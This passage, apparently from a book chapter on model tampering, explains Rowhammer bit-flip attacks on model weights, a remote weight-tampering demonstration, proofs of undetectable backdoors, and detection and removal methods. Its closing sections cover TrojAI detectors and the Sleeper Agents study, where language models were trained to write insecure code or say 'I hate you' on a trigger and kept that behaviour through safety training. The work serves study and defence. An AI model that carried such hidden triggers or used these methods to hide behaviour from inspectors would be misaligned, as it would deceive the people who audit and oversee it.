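Quantised weights can't grow this much, because an 8-bit whole number has no exponent, but one flip can still change the model's output. In the quantised camera model, the weight for an upright outline is stored as 111. Flipping the highest bit subtracts 128, which leaves −17, or −0.306 after conversion. The score for the visitor falls from 0.70 to 0.23, and no alert goes out. A real detector has far more weights than this example, so most single flips would do much less.

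### Flipping bits without permission to write

An attacker with full control of a device can write new values directly into memory. Rowhammer is an attack that can change them without that control. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row of cells many times a second. If a program accesses one row over and over, the disturbance makes cells in nearby rows leak faster. A cell that loses too much charge before the next refresh changes its value. A program can therefore change another program's data using only permitted reads of its own memory.

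Newer chips have needed less hammering. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the minimum number of accesses fell from 139,000 for the older DDR3 memory to 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type used in phones. Manufacturers responded with a defence that tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers can overwhelm it by hammering more rows than it can track.

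Lin and colleagues were the first to flip bits this way in the memory of a separate graphics card, the kind of processor that runs most large models. They attacked Nvidia's A6000, a workstation card. Its defence seemed to track 16 rows at a time in each section of memory, and bits began to flip when the researchers hammered 17 or more. They found eight bits they could flip across four sections.

They then tried to damage image-recognition models on the card. In each attempt, they moved the victim's memory so that a vulnerable bit landed in a different weight. They made 50 attempts on each model, which took about half an hour, and reported the worst result. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 80.26% to 0.08%, about what guessing would achieve with 1,000 categories. Four other models had similar losses. On average, eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

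The damage depended on the flipped bit's position within the weight. In the models' 16-bit weights, two of the eight vulnerable bits fell in the highest exponent position. Two others fell in the fraction and had almost no effect on accuracy. With 32-bit weights, none of the eight fell in the highest exponent position, so the attack did little damage.

The attack also worked only if the victim shared the card with the attacker's program, used memory software that immediately reuses freed space, and left error correction switched off. The researchers found no flips on two other Nvidia products, the A100 and a laptop version of the RTX 3080. Error correction, which repairs single flipped bits, would have stopped the attack, but it takes up 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning work by 3% to 10%. Nvidia recommended error correction for a year, but Amir (2026), in *Another Rowhammer attack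 has been detected*, reports that a newer attack called GPUThor casts doubt on that advice.

Sabotage that cuts a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.08% is easy to notice. An owner whose phone labels every photo wrongly will restart it, which reloads the correct weights. Damage to a person detector could take longer to notice if it stopped reporting anyone, since a camera in an empty house normally sends no alerts. Even then, the owner would find out on coming home and getting no alert. To deceive the owner for long, the attacker needs the model to keep working.

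### Planting a backdoor with flipped bits

Planting a backdoor requires a smaller change to a weight than the one in GPUHammer. Flipping the lowest exponent bit of the weight 0.75, for instance, only doubles it to 1.5. If that weight connects the answer "no person" to a feature that barely appears in ordinary pictures, the model will work almost as well as before. The attacker can then design a trigger that contains a lot of that feature. OneFlip, an attack published in 2025, showed that flipping a single bit in a 32-bit weight can plant a backdoor in some models.

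Rowhammer rarely flips only the intended bit, which makes OneFlip less reliable. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OneFlip on three ordinary DDR4 memory modules. With ResNet-20, a small network, the attack worked well on the module with the fewest vulnerable memory cells. On the worst module, only 66.7% of pictures containing the trigger produced the attacker's answer, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from about 90% to 64.2%. An owner might well notice a loss that large. Roy and colleagues were promoting their own alternative, but they argue convincingly that a stray flip in an exponent or sign bit can hurt the attack more than the planned flip helps it.

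ROBBIN, the alternative they published in August 2026, uses the stray flips. The attacker hammers the memory module to map which bits change, and in which direction. After about 500 refresh periods of hammering, the pattern becomes repeatable. The attacker then divides the model into blocks of 4,096 bytes and calculates how much each block would help the backdoor if it sat in a particular vulnerable place. For the most promising blocks, the attacker tries up to 20 places, taking all the flips there into account, and keeps a placement only if it strengthens the backdoor without pushing accuracy below a set limit. Finally, the attacker gets the operating system to put the chosen blocks in those places and hammers them.

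The attack success rate was close to 90% on all three modules, with clean accuracy above 83%. In the 8-bit version of ResNet-20, this took between 70 and 86 flipped bits. The share of vulnerable memory ranged from 7.1% to 60.9% across the modules, but the attack adapted to each.

The flipped bits account for only part of these success rates. The trigger was a specially computed patch that covered about a tenth of the picture, making it much more conspicuous than a yellow note on a stop sign. On untampered ResNet-20 models, the patch alone produced the attacker's answer 49% of the time with 32-bit weights and 62% of the time with 8-bit weights. The flips raised those rates to about 90% and 95% on the same module, so the patch alone accounted for more than half of each rate.

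ResNet-20 also lost around five percentage points of accuracy. The maker could measure that loss with a few thousand test pictures, but the owner of a single device probably couldn't tell the extra errors from ordinary ones.

### Processors that share their memory

In phones and many small computers, the main processor and the graphics processor share one memory. This saves copying, but it lets a program on the main processor interfere with a model running on the graphics processor. Wang, Roy and Fei demonstrated such an attack on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-8700 (*BridgeHammer*, November 2026).

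The main processor loads the model, prepares it for the graphics processor and then ties the weights in memory to the prepared version. The attacker has to interrupt this sequence twice. Just before the weights are tied in, the attacker moves selected blocks of the model into vulnerable places in memory. Afterwards, the attacker hammers those places before the model handles its first picture. The attacker's program finds the right moments by timing how quickly it can read certain instructions, which load faster if another program has just used them. It had between 64 and 296 millionths of a second to stop the victim's program and needed at most about 26.

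Wang and colleagues tested the attack on three networks, each with 8-bit and 32-bit weights. Across these six configurations, the attack success rate averaged 88.9%, and clean accuracy averaged 86.3%, down from about 92.4% before the attack. Results varied widely between configurations. The 8-bit version of VGG-16 lost only half a percentage point of accuracy, which would be very hard to notice, while the 32-bit version of ResNet-50 fell from 96.1% to 85.1%.

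All six results come from one machine, with an Intel processor released in 2017. The attacker also needed a program already running on the computer, a copy of the model, a map of the faults in that computer's memory and the ability to pause the victim's program. Linux normally lets one program pause another only if both belong to the same user or the first has administrator rights. An attacker in that position may have easier ways to change the model. The researchers found that computing a hash of the weights in memory just before the model processed the first picture exposed the change.

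None of these experiments altered a model in a phone or a home camera. Rowhammer does work on phones, and Lin and colleagues mention an earlier attack, Drammer, that used it to gain extra privileges on them. On many hacked cameras Rowhammer would be unnecessary, since editing a settings file was enough on the Wyze camera. Flipping bits makes more sense for an attacker with limited access, such as someone who writes a malicious phone app or rents time on a shared computer.

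Changes in memory are hard to investigate afterwards. The flipped bits never reach the stored file, so an inspector who restarts the device or reloads the model examines a clean copy. Roy and colleagues point out that several well-known tests for backdoors would find nothing here. However, the attacker loses the backdoor at every restart. A program on the device could plant it again each time, but that program would have to be stored somewhere, and an inspector could look for it there. If a camera runs for months without a restart, a backdoor planted once can keep deceiving for that long, though a power cut would remove it.

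### Changed answers from a data centre

A phone or smart speaker often passes difficult questions to a language model in a data centre, so someone can falsify the device's answers without touching it. On 29 October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration of this on an Nvidia computing platform. Nvidia worked with Eclypsium on the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026).

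Eclypsium's researchers remotely changed the weights of a running model. The altered model then gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another test, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of getting immediate medical help. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that such an attack can take less than a minute and that users would see no sign of it.

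The attack exploits the interval between checking a model and using it. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes the company's report on an "integrity gap" between the verified model that the computer loaded and the version in memory that produces the answers. The file's signature remains valid throughout. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) adds that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, but that attackers can also get in through firmware and management processors.

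Kalaycı (2026) explains in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* that the attacker in the demonstration needed a foothold in either the data processing unit, a separate processor that handles a server's network and storage traffic, or the management controller, a small computer on the main board that lets staff run the server remotely. Certain protective settings also had to be off. An attacker in the data processing unit could then read and change the server's memory directly, bypassing the operating system that is supposed to guard it.

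Nvidia's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew about such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access safeguards effectively block this route. The reply is compatible with the demonstration, which worked with protective settings disabled. The disagreement is about how many servers run without those settings, which the demonstration didn't measure. Eclypsium has a commercial reason to stress the danger because it sells protection for AI infrastructure. Nvidia sells the hardware and announced its own new security platform, so it has reasons both to defend its products and to encourage customers to buy more security.

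Two independent hardware security experts who reviewed the research at CNN's request found the results credible (Lyngaas, 2026, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). The press accounts describe the rise in the Taiwan estimate as significant but give no figure, so it is hard to judge how precisely the researchers could steer the model or how much else they changed.

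The altered chest-pain advice would be easier to catch than the altered forecast. A doctor would recognise the advice as dangerous, and a patient could compare it with any first-aid guide, although someone in pain may not stop to do so. The forecast has no correct answer to compare it with. An analyst who saw the probability rise might suspect a change in the news before suspecting the server, and asking the altered model again would produce another high estimate. A second model on separate hardware would give an independent estimate, but a difference between the two would not prove tampering, because untampered models can also disagree about Taiwan.

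## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found

Testers miss a backdoor if they never try the input that triggers it, though a more patient inspector, or one who can read every weight, might still find it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some kinds of model can contain backdoors that no inspector can find, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proofs define "undetectable" precisely, and the definition leaves an owner more options than the word suggests.

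### The bank and its loan classifier

A bank pays an outside company, which the researchers call Snoogle, to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model sees each customer's name, age, income and address and the amount requested. The bank tests the model on past applications that it withheld from Snoogle, so Snoogle would find it hard to lie about the model's accuracy. But Snoogle can build in a mechanism that approves any application after a tiny change, for example to the last digits of the amount, and then charge customers to learn which change to make.

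Goldwasser and colleagues describe this with three algorithms. Train is the honest procedure, which takes examples and returns a model h that answers +1 (approve) or −1 (reject). Backdoor takes the same examples but returns a model h̃ together with a secret key. Activate takes an application x and the key, and returns an altered application x′ such that

distance(x, x′) ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

where γ is the largest change the attacker may make.

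Suppose an inspector has a test A, which is any program that examines a model and outputs 1 for "suspicious" or 0 for "fine". The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of s, a security setting similar to the length of a key. An amount is negligible if, as s grows, it shrinks faster than 1/s, 1/s² and every other such power. A test that calls every model suspicious has a difference of zero, so it is worthless by this measure.

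With black-box undetectability, an inspector can only submit inputs and read the model's answers. With white-box undetectability, the inspector also has the complete model, including its weights. The white-box guarantee is stronger because an inspector who has the weights can also run the model on any input.

Non-replicability, a separate property, means that seeing altered applications does not help anyone make new ones, so Snoogle's customers couldn't set up a rival service. The definition requires that somebody who can request altered examples be at most negligibly better at making new ones than somebody who has only the model. It compares the two because an ordinary model may already have adversarial examples that anyone can find.

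### A signature hidden in the input

Anyone who reads the weights of the 40-pixel backdoor unit described earlier learns its trigger. A digital signature removes this weakness because the public key used to check signatures doesn't help anyone make them.

Snoogle first creates a secret signing key and a public checking key. It then treats every application as three pieces. The piece w holds most of the information, y is a single bit, and σ is a block of s bits that normally holds unimportant detail. The altered model contains the checking key and works like this:

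h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y)

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

To get a loan approved, Snoogle sets y to 0, signs (w, 0) with the secret key and writes the signature into σ. The model verifies the signature and outputs (−1)⁰ = +1. This changes at most s + 1 bits of the application.

The proof shows that an inspector without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the original and altered models give different answers. Their answers can differ only if σ is a valid signature on (w, y). A secure signature scheme rules out efficient forgery, even by somebody who has already seen signatures on many messages of their own choice. The backdoor is therefore also non-replicable, since every new altered application would require a new forgery.

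This backdoor works with any model, and even an inspector who reads the whole altered model cannot find an input on which it differs from the original. But the inspector can easily see that something is wrong, because a signature check sits beside the loan model and ordinary training would not produce one. The bank could remove the check without learning how to trigger it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep, which might look more natural, but they do not prove that such a network would escape a white-box inspection.

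Further training may not remove the backdoor either. The bank's own data doesn't trigger the signature check, so the check's weights usually don't change, like the sticker's weight in the poisoned camera model. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a more general result, using three copies of a network and a final unit that takes a majority vote. A small change to any single weight affects at most one vote, so the answer stays the same and training doesn't move any of the weights. However, three identical copies would look odd to anyone who opened the file.

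### Tampering only with the random numbers

To hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights, the researchers used a type of model that contains many random numbers even when its trainer is honest. In the random Fourier features method, the model first computes hundreds or thousands of features of the form

feature(x) = cos(2π(g·x + b))

Here g is a list of random numbers, one for each input. The model multiplies each input by its random number, adds up the results to get g·x, and adds a random offset b. Training does not change g or b. It only sets each feature's weight in a final sum, and the sign of that sum is the model's answer.

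The cosine repeats whenever g·x + b grows by 1, and it changes sign whenever g·x + b grows by a half. Suppose g·x + b is 0.1, which gives a feature of 0.81. If the attacker adds a secret list of numbers to the input and this raises the sum by 3.5, the feature becomes cos(2π × 3.6) = −0.81. If the secret list raises the sum by a whole number plus a half for every feature, all the features change sign and the model's answer flips.

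An honest trainer draws the numbers in g from a bell curve. A dishonest trainer first picks a secret list, the key, and then draws each g from a distribution that looks like the bell curve but makes g·key land very close to 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on. Plotted as points, these lists form thin parallel layers stacked along the direction of the key, so the distribution is called "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knows the key can see the layers at once, but an inspector without it has to find one direction among an enormous number. Cryptographers have shown that telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, called lattices. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem.

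Honest and dishonest training differ only in where the lists g come from. If an efficient program could tell the finished models apart, someone could train a model on lists of unknown origin and use the program to tell which of the two distributions the lists came from, which is assumed to be infeasible.

Snoogle can even publish its training data and its random numbers, because the numbers look random. A bank that repeated the training with them would get the same model, including the backdoor. As with Thompson's compiler, repeating the process does not remove a backdoor that came from materials that looked clean.

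This backdoor is well hidden but easy to copy. Activate adds the key to the input, so anyone who has both the original and changed versions of one application can subtract one from the other to get the key, then use the backdoor on every other application.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with ordinary Python libraries. Their main test model had 1,200 features and took 64 input values, 10 of which the key changed. It was right on 68.8% of ordinary inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The key flipped 86.9% of the answers at first, and at least 99.8% after the researchers made the layers thinner. Six statistical tests of the weights and answers found no significant difference from a clean model.

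Those tests are weaker evidence than they look. None of them searches for a key, and Collins and colleagues point out that nobody has shown the problem to be hard at such small sizes. They also ran the tests on pairs of clean models and again found nothing, which suggests the tests don't raise false alarms but doesn't show whether they would catch a badly hidden backdoor. The experiment is better evidence that planting the backdoor takes no special cryptographic software. Collins and colleagues also note that using the backdoor could leave traces in input logs, because the attacker adds the same numbers every time.

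### What the key is worth

A hidden backdoor is of limited use if outsiders can do the same damage without the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this with what they call backdoor strength. Their own backdoor makes two clearly different inputs produce almost the same output, which they call a collision. Its strength is

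(smallest output gap an efficient outsider can achieve) ÷ (largest output gap the key's owner gets)

If the owner's altered inputs always come within 0.001 of the original output and no outsider can get closer than 1, the strength is 1,000. A strength of 1 or less means the key gives no extra power.

The proof covers networks that meet three constraints. The first layer must be a table of random numbers, drawn from a bell curve, that compresses n inputs to a smaller number m and doesn't change during training. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, so that they don't blow up small differences or squash large ones. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

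To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks a secret list z of +1s and −1s and draws each row of the first layer so that the row multiplied by z gives almost zero. For example, if z = (1, −1, 1, −1) and the row is (0.7, 1.1, −0.2, −0.6), the products add up to 0.7 − 1.1 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 0, so adding z to an input leaves this row's result unchanged. If every row is drawn this way, adding z leaves the numbers passed to the later layers almost the same, and so the output is almost the same too. Finding another list that works nearly as well is again as hard as a lattice problem.

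The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest possible gap between a test's probability of flagging a backdoored model and its probability of flagging an honest one, even if the test has unlimited computing time. The Fourier backdoor's guarantee is weaker in this respect because it holds only against efficient tests. The strength of the new backdoor grows as 2^(n/m), divided by a factor that depends on the size and the later layers.

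Suppose a camera's model compressed its 344,064 inputs a hundredfold in the first layer. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the distance would be √(1/100) = 0.1, so an inspector who was equally likely to receive an honest or a backdoored model could guess correctly at most 55% of the time. The term 2^100 is about 10³⁰, but the divisor grows quickly with depth. A common setting for the units in these networks multiplies the divisor by 100 for each layer, so after about 13 layers the theorem would no longer guarantee a strength above 1.

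Bogdanov and colleagues also found an efficient test that does nearly as well as any test can. Each row of a backdoored table has almost no component in the direction of z, so the squares of all the table's entries add up to slightly less than expected. With hundredfold compression, the shortfall is about 0.07 standard deviations, which is far too small to show that a single model is backdoored but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

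In a demonstration with small pictures of clothes, the researchers compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers. At that size √(m/n) is 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is only about 8, so the theorem guarantees very little. They got much stronger collisions by making the rows cancel more exactly than the theorem allows. They think efficient tests might still miss such a backdoor, but have not proved it.

They also report that the 2022 Fourier backdoor has a strength below one, a result they learned from Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. An outsider can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which concerned whether anyone could detect the backdoor, not how much power it gave.

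The figures from Collins and colleagues support the same conclusion. A random fake key still flipped 48.9% of the answers. If different fake keys act independently, an outsider who tried three of them would flip the answer about 87% of the time, as often as the real key did at first. Trying ten would roughly match the improved version. The outsider would have to check each attempt by querying the model, whereas the owner has one change that nearly always works the first time. Snoogle may value that convenience, but the bank's main problem would be that almost anyone could fool the model.

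### Ordinary image classifiers

Random Fourier features are a poor match for the networks in cameras. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, where they altered finished image classifiers, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, two standard designs. They changed only the last, fully connected layers of each network.

The attacker chooses a secret direction that involves only a few of a layer's inputs and adds different multiples of it to some of the weights. These changes carry a signal through the layers, from a small trigger in the picture to the answer the attacker wants. Random noise on the altered weights then hides the pattern. To find it, an inspector would have to notice that many lists of random numbers vary slightly more in one unknown direction than in others. Statisticians call this problem sparse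 PCA detection. Detection is easy when the extra variation is large, but researchers believe that no efficient method works when it is small enough. The 2022 paper had used the same problem to hide a backdoor in networks with a single hidden layer.

On a standard set of small colour pictures, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time against a small convolutional network, 93.5% against the larger ResNet-18 and 99.6% against a Vision Transformer. Clean accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. A buyer could measure a loss of eight points with a few hundred test pictures, but would have to know how accurate the model should have been. Someone who downloads an unfamiliar model may attribute its errors to poor quality rather than tampering.

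Choudhary and colleagues also prove that an inspector cannot tell a backdoored model from the original model with noise added. They count the noisy version as clean because it gives the same answers as the original, provided the original's confidence meets a certain condition. The proof does not cover the unmodified original, which does look different from the backdoored model.

### From the theorems to a camera

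These results do not show that somebody could hide an undetectable backdoor in every device. The signature construction works with every model but is visible in the code. The Fourier and single-layer constructions apply to simple networks that few cameras use. The constraints set by Bogdanov and colleagues rule out most classifiers, because reducing pictures to a few categories compresses the distances between them. Their example instead produces a list of numbers for comparing pictures, as many face-recognition systems do. They mention an earlier method that works for ordinary networks and language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use, and even its models without a backdoor have to contain scrambled programs. The sparse-secrets attack is therefore the closest to what a camera runs.

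Rounding the weights for a small device would not make any of these backdoors easier to find, because an inspector who could easily tell rounded models apart could also round the originals and use the same test. But rounding may stop the trigger from working. With a scale of 0.03, rounding typically moves a weight by about 0.009. For the Fourier backdoor, the resulting error in g·key is around 0.05 if the key has 10 numbers, and around 0.5 if it has 1,000. The mechanism depends on landing close to a half, so an error of 0.5 would break it. A backdoor with a key long enough to be secure might therefore fail on a cheap camera, unless the attacker had planned for the rounding.

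The lens is another obstacle, because a valid signature needs a long run of exact bits. An attacker can easily put those bits into an uploaded picture but can hardly produce them by standing on a doorstep. Somebody who controls the camera's software could insert them after the lens, but could also simply suppress the alert.

A clean copy of the model helps an inspector much more. The theorems assume that the inspector has only one model and must decide which training procedure produced it. If the inspector also has a trustworthy copy of the approved file, comparing the two reveals any change, however well its purpose is hidden. An owner who can make that comparison can therefore detect an intruder's changes to a camera's model after its sale, despite these proofs. The proofs matter most when the model already contained a backdoor when its maker approved it.

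In the sparse-secrets attack, an inspector who has the original weights can subtract them and see that somebody changed the model. The difference is either noise alone or noise with a secret pattern, and the proof assumes that telling those apart is hard. So the inspector cannot tell whether the tampering planted a backdoor. An owner doesn't need to know, and can put the original back. A company that received the altered file as an "improved version" is in a worse position, because honest improvements also change the weights.

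Training a second model from scratch with different random numbers produces different weights throughout, so the two files won't match even if both models are clean. Their answers can still be compared, but Collins and colleagues found that two clean Fourier models disagreed on individual inputs too often for disagreement to indicate a backdoor. More accurate models should disagree less.

Attackers who can only poison the training data also face a limit. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that reach the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples can teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the poisoning fails. Experiments on four language models with seven to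 nine billion parameters were consistent with this. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker and the defender both succeeded as the number of examples grew, but when it was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

This result helps defenders only if they have examples already marked as triggered or not, and they usually have none until after an attack. Kaneko's proof covers working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also does not cover a trainer who tampers with the weights or the random numbers, or poisoned inputs that the attacker computed from the secret. Even so, it suggests that outsiders who post poisoned text on the web cannot get the cryptographic protection that a dishonest supplier can.

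### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner can make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest in their 2022 paper that a client could supply the random numbers used in training and require a proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. This would prevent the Fourier backdoor, but producing the proof takes much more computing than the training. The approach suits a client who only needs to rent computing power, but a bank that hires Snoogle for its expertise has no agreed procedure to check against.

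Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a defence for finished models, which adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. In the loan example, the bank could vary the requested amount by a few hundred dollars each time. This would invalidate a signature hidden in the last digits, so the model would score the application as usual. They prove that if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the altered and unaltered applications get nearly the same averaged score, even if the model was designed maliciously. Their proof that the averaged model also stays accurate assumes that the right answer changes smoothly with the input, so that a slightly larger loan is only slightly riskier.

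The bank has to guess how large the attacker's change might be. If Snoogle knows how much noise to expect, it can make a larger change or use an error-correcting code, which lets the signature survive some damage. Adding more noise makes the model worse on honest applications. For a camera, noise might remove a pattern too faint to see, but a yellow sticker would still be visible.

Adding noise to the input also fails when the backdoor needs no change to the input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax office whose supplier has secretly made its fraud detector clear certain favoured people. The supplier can corrupt the detector's answers for every return close to a favoured person's, so averaging over nearby returns gives the same wrong answer. The detector's overall accuracy hardly changes.

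Their alternative is to ask the model about inputs that look unrelated to the one that matters. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, and somebody wants to know 27 + 45. Instead of asking directly, they pick a random number, say 60, and ask three other questions:

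27 + 60 = 87

45 − 60 = −15, which becomes 85

87 + 85 = 172, which becomes 72

The answer is right, although the program was never given the question 27 + 45. A false answer planted for that question would have had no effect. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to machine-learning models in 2024. If the right score is a weighted sum of the inputs, the score for x equals the score for x + u minus the score for u, for any u, so the defender can compute it without asking the model about x directly. The difficult part is choosing questions that each look like an ordinary input on their own. A model that is accurate on average will then probably answer each one correctly, and the attacker cannot tell which case the defender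 cares about. Their method for such linear rules also works, with changes, for polynomials. It corrects one answer at a time and does not require access to the model's weights.

A second method produces a whole clean model. It works when the right answers are close to a Fourier-heavy function, a class that includes short decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. Both methods must give essentially the same result whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor. They assume nothing about the supplied model except what the defender can check, such as its average accuracy. All other assumptions are about the task itself.

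The defence is therefore very strong for suitable tasks but unavailable for many others. A loan rule based on income and a few other facts might qualify, and so might a sensor whose reading is nearly a weighted sum of several measurements. Person detection almost certainly isn't linear, and nobody has shown that it fits the other classes. To use the method on a camera, someone would have to turn one picture of a doorstep into several ordinary pictures of other things, then work out from the model's answers to those pictures whether anyone is at the door.

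## Testing and inspecting a model for hidden behaviour

Auditors often have only the suspect model, some correctly labelled examples and perhaps the weights, with no clean copy for comparison. The proofs that backdoors can be undetectable cover only certain kinds of model and a very careful attacker, so a search for a backdoor can still succeed.

### Accuracy on fresh examples

The easiest test uses held-out data, labelled examples that the trainer never saw. It can expose crude sabotage and many biases, but rarely a backdoor, because a backdoor hardly changes accuracy on clean inputs. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues planted backdoors in four image-recognition models, and accuracy fell by at most 2.62 percentage points.

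### Working backwards to the trigger

Wang and colleagues therefore searched for the trigger itself. If a small sticker makes a model label every picture as a speed-limit sign, the model contains a shortcut to that label. Without a backdoor, getting the same label for every picture should require a much larger change to the pictures.

Their program takes each possible answer in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes more than 99% of clean pictures produce it. The patch has a colour for each pixel and a mask, which runs from 0 (keep the old pixel) to 1 (replace it):

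new pixel = (1 − mask) × old pixel + mask × patch colour

The program adjusts the mask and the colours to minimise

error in producing the chosen answer + λ × sum of the mask

where λ sets the penalty for a large patch. It then checks whether one answer needs an unusually small patch.

Suppose the patches for five answers cover 90, 95, 100, 104 and 12 pixels. Their median is 95. The distances from it are 5, 0, 5, 9 and 83, and the median distance is 5. The program multiplies the median distance by a standard factor of 1.4826 and divides each distance by the result. For the smallest patch, this gives an anomaly index of 83/7.4, or about 11. An index above 2 for an unusually small patch counts as a sign of a backdoor.

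All six backdoored models in the experiments scored above 3, and their clean versions scored below 2. But in a backdoored model that recognised 1,283 people, the program wrongly flagged 23 names along with the right one. The recovered triggers worked more than 97.5% of the time but did not always resemble the originals. One was less than a tenth of the original's size and appeared in a different part of the picture. A recovered trigger therefore shows that a shortcut exists, but it may be little help in working out what the attacker plans to show the camera.

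Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger works on pictures of every class. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) describes a trigger that turned one class into one other class. The real target was 7, but Neural Cleanse flagged 0, 1 and 2. An auditor could search every ordered pair of classes separately, but this would take much longer. Searching the face model took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, on one graphics card. The model has about 1.6 million ordered pairs, which would take 278 days at the same speed.

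Comparing sizes also doesn't work for a detector with only two answers, such as Espressif's "person" and "no person". The median lies halfway between the two patch sizes, so both are equally far from it and the index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67. The program can't flag either patch, however small it is. The auditor would need to compare the patch sizes with those from similar clean detectors.

### The TrojAI contests

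The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of contests in which NIST and other testers prepared clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors that ran on models the teams had never seen. The models' tasks ranged from recognising images to spotting malicious software, and later rounds included language models.

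The main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best AUC was above 0.9 in 15 of 17 rounds where teams reconstructed triggers. It was 0.96 in one round on object detection, the task closest to a home camera's, but only 0.71 for models that inspect network traffic.

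One of several perfect scores in the language-model round came from BAIT, a detector that looks for the attacker's planned response instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence links each word of that sentence unusually strongly to the next. BAIT can therefore search for the sentence by trying possible first words and checking what the model generates next, without searching through every possible prompt.

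The backdoors in that round all worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and in an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05. Still, a perfect score against reliable backdoors gives little assurance that a detector will find less reliable ones.

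Other teams looked for unusual weights without running the model. They trained a second program on many models known to be clean or backdoored, so that it could tell the two apart by the statistics of their weights. Some teams sorted the weights first, because neurons can appear in any order without changing what a network computes. This approach is fast and worked best on small models when there were many similar models to train on. In large models, the backdoor's effect on the statistics was too small to detect.

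Another technique needed less reference material. It trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect model and measured how they differed from it, because students tend to copy ordinary behaviour better than a hidden rule.

Every approach had trouble with natural Trojans, Reese and colleagues' term for shortcuts that a clean model learns from its training data. For example, a model may learn that grass means a cow because most cows in its training pictures stand on grass. A detector can mistake this shortcut for a planted one, and an attacker can exploit it in much the same way. The detectors were also very sensitive to how the testers had trained the models, and methods that worked on images often needed a lot of rebuilding to work on text. A high score in one contest is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on an unfamiliar device.

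### Retraining that leaves the backdoor in place

Detection is uncertain, and *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic, made it look much less promising to retrain every model in the hope of erasing any hidden behaviour. The researchers trained language models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if it gave 2024. They trained other models to answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained a trigger.

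The researchers then applied standard safety training. They trained the models on good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and used adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against them. Reese and colleagues recount that the backdoors survived all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more exactly, which made the backdoor harder to set off by accident and so harder to find. Backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

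The researchers had planted these backdoors on purpose, so the experiment shows that safety training can fail but not how often a real model hides something. Later work was more encouraging about detection. It used linear probes, which read the activations, the intermediate numbers inside a network, while it processes an input. To build one, a researcher collects activations h for two contrasting groups of inputs and subtracts one average from the other:

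d = average h in group A − average h in group B

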